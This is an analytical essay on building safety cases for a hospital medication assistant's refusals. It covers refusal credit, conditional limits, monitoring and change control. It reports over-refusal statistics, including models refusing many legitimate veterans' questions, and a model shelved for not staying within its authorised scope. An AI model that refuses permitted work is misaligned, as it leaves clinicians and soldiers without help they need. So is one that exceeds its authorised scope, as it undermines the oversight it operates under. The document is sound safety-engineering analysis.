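If the safety case can't count on refusals, the hospital has to assume that the model answers all 7,300 dangerous requests it receives each year. A dose-limit check that misses 5% of dangerous answers would then let through 365 a year. To let through fewer than one a year, the safeguards other than refusals must together miss fewer than 1 in 7,300.

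The hospital can also reduce the number of demands. Its software could show a pharmacy-approved page whenever a nurse asks about a slow-release tablet, so the model never receives the question. If measures like this removed 99% of the demands, 73 would remain, and the other safeguards could miss up to about 1 in 73.

The main objection is that this treatment ignores real protection. If the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, it prevents more than 7,200 dangerous answers a year, whether or not the safety case counts them. A hospital that can't meet the 1 in 7,300 target might also reject a tool that would have prevented other mistakes, as the tool at Penda Health did.

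Nuclear plant design provides a partial answer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that steps in when readings drift, and a shutdown system. The safety argument rests on the shutdown system, but the limitation system is still worth having because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and it makes them rarer. Refusals can likewise reduce how often the dose-limit check has to intervene, even if the safety case gives them no credit.

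This answers the complaint about wasted protection, but not the one about useful tools going unused. Giving refusals no credit seems right where one answer could kill and ordinary software can block it, as with spinal vincristine. It is harder to justify for a mistake that a nurse would notice and correct within a minute.

### Measured credit

A safety case that takes measured credit for refusals uses the upper confidence bound as their failure rate. The closest precedent is *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, which gives an AI component a share of the permitted dangerous failures. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing might be enough for some AI systems that pose no immediate, frequent danger to life, if the assumptions behind the testing hold. They add that typical AI benchmarks aren't statistically valid in this sense. A medication assistant may be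 too dangerous for testing alone to be enough.

Measured credit is attractive because it increases only as evidence accumulates. After 299 clean demands, the hospital has to plan for 73 missed refusals a year, and after 2,995 it has to plan for 7.3. Refusals alone could meet the limit of one a year only after about 21,900 clean demands, which is three years of the ward's traffic. A busier ward would also need three years, because it would have to show a proportionally lower failure rate.

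One objection concerns rare faults. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two hypothetical systems that each fail once in a million demands. The first has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million demands, and the second has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. A billion demands would expose all the faults in the first system but only 1% of those in the second.

A test would still measure the same overall failure rate for both systems, so the example doesn't invalidate the upper bound. But it does make it less likely that staff can reach a low rate by fixing the failures they find. If missed refusals come from thousands of rare wordings, correcting the ten that staff have found will hardly change the total.

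Refusal rate can also be the wrong thing to measure, because a model that often refuses isn't necessarily safe. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested eight models in mental-health conversations designed to draw out harmful replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate, 85.9%, and Gemini 2.5 had one of the lowest, 3.8%, but the harmful attempts succeeded 97.0% of the time against both. Honest nurses don't try to draw out harmful replies, so the 97.0% success rate doesn't apply to a ward.

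Feakins, Habli and Morgan object more broadly to safety cases that rest on tests just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Bloomfield and Rushby quantify the value of those decisions. After a system has run for some number of hours without failure, testing alone gives only an even chance that it will run for as many hours again without failing. If the design evidence also makes an assessor 95% confident that the system has no faults, she can expect about ten times as many further hours without failure.

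A hospital that downloads a model has little design evidence, so it can't claim the tenfold extension. It can still argue that an upper bound from realistic tests is far more informative than assuming that every refusal fails. That seems right for planning and for comparing builds, but a measured rate is weak as the only support for a claim about patients' lives.

### Conditional credit

Under conditional credit, refusals count at the measured rate for named hazards, inputs and configurations, and get no credit anywhere else. The hospital might count refusals of typed questions about tablets on a tested list, in conversations of no more than five messages, with one build at a temperature of zero. Refusals of spoken questions or questions about injections would not count.

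Lee, Zhu and colleagues recommend that claims state their context and assumptions, because prompts, retrieved documents and connected tools can all change how a model behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a related idea from self-driving cars, the *operational design domain*, which is the range of circumstances in which a system may operate. A car might be approved for motorways and have to hand over control when it leaves them. Neither work applies the idea to refusals.

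Assessing the reliability of refusals separately for each kind of question fits the evidence better than applying one failure rate to all of them. If the assistant refuses consistently on questions about tablets but erratically on questions about doses, the safety case can rely on its refusals for tablets and give them less weight for doses.

The conditions protect patients only if something enforces them. A nurse on a night shift won't remember that the tests covered typed questions but not spoken ones, so the hospital's software has to filter out requests that fall outside the conditions and send them to a pharmacist. If the filter wrongly passes 1% of the 4,380 demands a year outside the conditions, about 44 reach the model, and the safety case has to count all of them as dangerous answers. Missed refusals within the conditions would add only about three a year, so the filter matters far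 more than the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby require strong evidence for whatever detects that a system has left its domain, and they think a detector with a simple task might work without AI. For the hospital, a program that checks whether a drug's code is on a list would be much easier to trust than a second language model that judges whether a question is about tablets.

Narrow conditions also require more evidence overall. A bound of 0.1% for all tablets together takes 2,995 clean demands, while a separate 0.1% bound for each of ten drug groups would take almost 30,000. The hospital can pool groups that pose similar dangers, but the bound then applies only to their average.

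A hospital could also abuse the conditions by narrowing them after each failure until only successes remain. It should write the conditions down before testing and keep any failures on record when it changes them. If the conditions become so narrow that a lookup table could answer every question, the hospital should use the table instead of the model.

Despite these drawbacks, conditional credit seems the most defensible choice for the assistant. It lets the hospital benefit from a good test without applying the result to untested requests.

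### Over-refusal as a loss of function

An assistant that declined everything would satisfy a safety case that limited only missed refusals. Bloomfield and Rushby raise the same problem with simple emergency brakes for self-driving cars, which may intervene too often and too abruptly to be acceptable. Over-refusal therefore needs its own limit, based on what happens to the patient when the assistant does not answer.

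A single limit on the average over-refusal rate isn't enough, because urgent requests need a stricter one. At a 1% over-refusal rate, most of the 7,200 or so needless refusals a year would lead only to a phone call. But if 20 legitimate requests a day are urgent, about 73 of those refusals would be of urgent requests. A limit of 0.1% for urgent requests would reduce that to about seven.

The count of refusals has to include more than replies that say "I can't help with that". *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which studies how refusals can harm people seeking mental-health support, also counts replies that steer the conversation to another topic. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests whether models can check treatment recommendations for cancer patients. Some recommendations are only partly supported and need a clinician's review. The paper uses "clinical over-refusal" both for rejecting one of these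 outright and for approving one without the necessary caveats. The second error seems closer to a missing hand-over to a clinician, and the hospital should count it separately because it is dangerous in a different way.

The disagreement over limits is sharpest in military use. EdgeRunner AI, the company behind *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, builds military models and wants closed ones never to refuse. Of its 221 questions from veterans, GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%, Claude 4.5 Opus 45.1% and DeepSeek R1 25.8%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% and, probably because of a separate filter, gave blank replies to another 12.8%, which are no more useful than refusals to a soldier who needs the answer.

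The veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures overstate refusals in everyday military use. Since all the questions were legitimate, a model that answered anything would get a perfect score, and the test couldn't show what harm that could cause. EdgeRunner AI makes a good case for a very low limit on needless refusals, but that is different from having no refusals at all.

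In a related dispute, the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* reports that Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary for research, warned that the military might get used to a model and then be blocked in an urgent situation. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that he also objected to a company's policy preference being "baked into the model". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

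Michael worries that a model won't act when lives depend on it, while Amodei worries that it will act wrongly. But much of the dispute is about who decides which uses are legitimate, and measurement can't settle that. Once someone with the authority has decided, a safety case can set a limit for each kind of error.

The courts haven't settled it either. In August 2026 a federal judge blocked the department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, citing free speech and due process, according to news reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026).

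### The hospital's argument written out

This example of conditional credit uses invented numbers. The assistant accepts only typed questions about tablets and capsules on a tested list. Nurses open it from the patient's electronic prescription, which supplies the drug's name. Of the ward's 7,300 demands a year, 2,920 meet these conditions. Software sends the rest to a pharmacist or to an approved page, and the dose-limit check screens every reply from the model.

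The main claim is that, on this ward and in this configuration, fewer than one dangerous answer a year reaches a nurse and legitimate requests get usable help within stated limits. Six smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance limit | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software keeps outside requests from the model | 2,625 outside requests, none passed | At most 5 a year get through | Nurses reword a question to fit the form |
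| The model declines dangerous requests within the conditions | 2,995 demands in separate conversations, no missed refusals | At most 0.1% missed | Invented requests are easier than real ones |
| The dose-limit check blocks dangerous answers | 200 known dangerous answers, no more than 12 passed | At most 10% pass | One cause defeats both the model and the check |
| Urgent legitimate requests get usable help | 2,995 urgent requests, all with an answer or the approved page within ten seconds | At most 0.1% without help | The page is out of date |
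| Routine over-refusals are rare | 2,000 legitimate requests, no more than 12 needless refusals | At most 1% | Nurses stop asking, so nobody sees the refusals |
| The ward runs what the staff tested | Nightly comparison of files and settings | No unapproved difference | A fault appears only under heavy load |

The argument has to explain why the first three limits add up to the main claim. Within the conditions, 2,920 demands with a 0.1% failure rate give 2.9 dangerous answers a year. Refusals get no credit outside the conditions, so the five requests that slip through count as five more. The check may pass 10% of the total:

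(2,920 × 0.001 + 5) × 0.10 = 0.79 dangerous answers a year.

The result is slightly below one, and the outside requests account for more than half of it. Each of the three limits holds with 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. The hospital would need larger tests to claim 95% confidence in the whole calculation.

The doubts in the last column also need to be addressed. The ward produces only eight demands a day within the conditions, so collecting 2,995 real ones would take just over a year, and pharmacists would have to write most of the test requests instead. They could reduce the doubt about whether these requests represent real ones by writing them without seeing the assistant's replies, and by checking whether the assistant does equally well on the few hundred real requests they have.

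A more serious doubt is that a model may not refuse when a retrieved document is wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical questions with evidence or treatments that contradicted the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, found no refusals in a random sample of 1,600 answers, and a manual check of 100 cases supported its labels. The false evidence often misled the models. If the ward's search returns an old protocol that permits crushing a slow-release tablet, the assistant might follow it even if it refuses reliably without the protocol. The hospital should therefore include wrong protocols in the test, or turn the search off for drugs on the do-not-crush list.

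Some risk will remain. If nurses acted on bad advice as often as the clinicians in the sixteen Kenyan clinics did, they would follow about one dangerous answer every two years. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain that a safety case needs a *risk owner*, who either accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it. In Britain the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner can stop when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Taking the tablet's name from the electronic prescription costs little, so a hospital could hardly justify leaving that out.

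The hospital should also compare the result with the ward as it is now. Lee, Zhu and colleagues note that people often judge AI systems against human or automated systems that nobody certified. If nurses who phone the pharmacy get a dangerous answer only once in five years, an assistant that meets every limit in the table could still make the ward less safe.

### Keeping the argument true

The argument covers one assistant on one ward at one time. Feakins, Habli and Morgan insist that a safety case should last from the start of development until the system goes out of use. They also warn against "paper safety", in which the document serves only to approve a decision already made.

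The easiest protection is to keep using the tested version. The hospital can store the exact weights, server software, settings, system prompt and drug list, and require approval for any change. A hospital that rents a model needs a contract that fixes the version because, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out, an unannounced update by the provider would undermine the test results. Without such a contract, the hospital's safety case should not rely on refusals.

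A model's replies can change even if its weights stay fixed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in the hardware and software that served its Claude models. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A third could make the software drop the most probable next token.

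Anthropic didn't report any effect on refusals, but the third fault could cause one. If "I'm" is the most probable first word and the software drops it, the reply may begin with "To" and continue with instructions. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve users.

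The hospital could do the same on a small scale by drawing 50 test demands a day from a large pool and sending them through the live assistant at random times. If missed refusals rose to 12%, as they might after someone installed a bad build, the test would almost certainly show a failure on the first day. A rise to 1% would show up within a week about 97% of the time. A rise from 0.05% to 0.1% could go unnoticed for months.

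Planned changes need tests before they reach the ward:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, build or system prompt | All of them |
| New server software or graphics card | A paired comparison with the old setup, then all tests if the difference exceeds the margin |
| New medicines on the list | Requests about those medicines, and a random sample of the others |
| New protocols in the document search | Requests that the new protocols might answer, including dangerous ones |
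| New kinds of patient or question | A new test set that matches the new mix of requests |

Staff can also watch for warning signs before anyone is injured. Bloomfield and Rushby call these *safety performance indicators*. Their example is a self-driving car that should keep a metre away from pedestrians. If it often comes closer, something is wrong even though it hasn't hit anyone.

The dose-limit check provides a similar indicator for the hospital. At the limits in the table, the model would produce about eight dangerous answers a year, and the check would block most of them. If the model and the filter perform as the argument assumes, there is about a 3% chance that a pharmacist will confirm three such blocks in a given month. Three confirmed blocks in a month would therefore suggest that the model or the filter is performing worse than assumed, and staff should investigate without waiting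 for a dangerous answer to reach a nurse.

When a dangerous answer gets through, the incident report should record the request, the reply, the configuration, the retrieved documents and the server load at the time. Without these details, nobody can reproduce the failure. The hospital can enter the failure in a *hazard log*, which tracks each hazard and who is responsible for dealing with it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults improves long-term safety even when some repairs are imperfect. Their caution about very rare faults still applies, so a repaired assistant needs to be tested on new requests before the safety case relies on its refusals again.

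In the US, a medical device maker can agree some changes with the FDA in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 for devices with AI, a maker with an authorised plan can make those changes without a new submission. The plan might include a move from a 16-bit to an 8-bit build, provided that the new build meets the same limits for missed refusals and over-refusals. It can't cover an update that a model provider makes without telling the device maker.

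All of these limits depend on someone being willing to stop a deployment. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. The company did this with a great deal of money at stake. Staying within an authorised scope differs from refusing a request, but a model has to do both every time it matters. The hospital should decide before testing begins who can switch the assistant off, and make sure that the ward can return to the pharmacist's phone line and the approved pages the same night.
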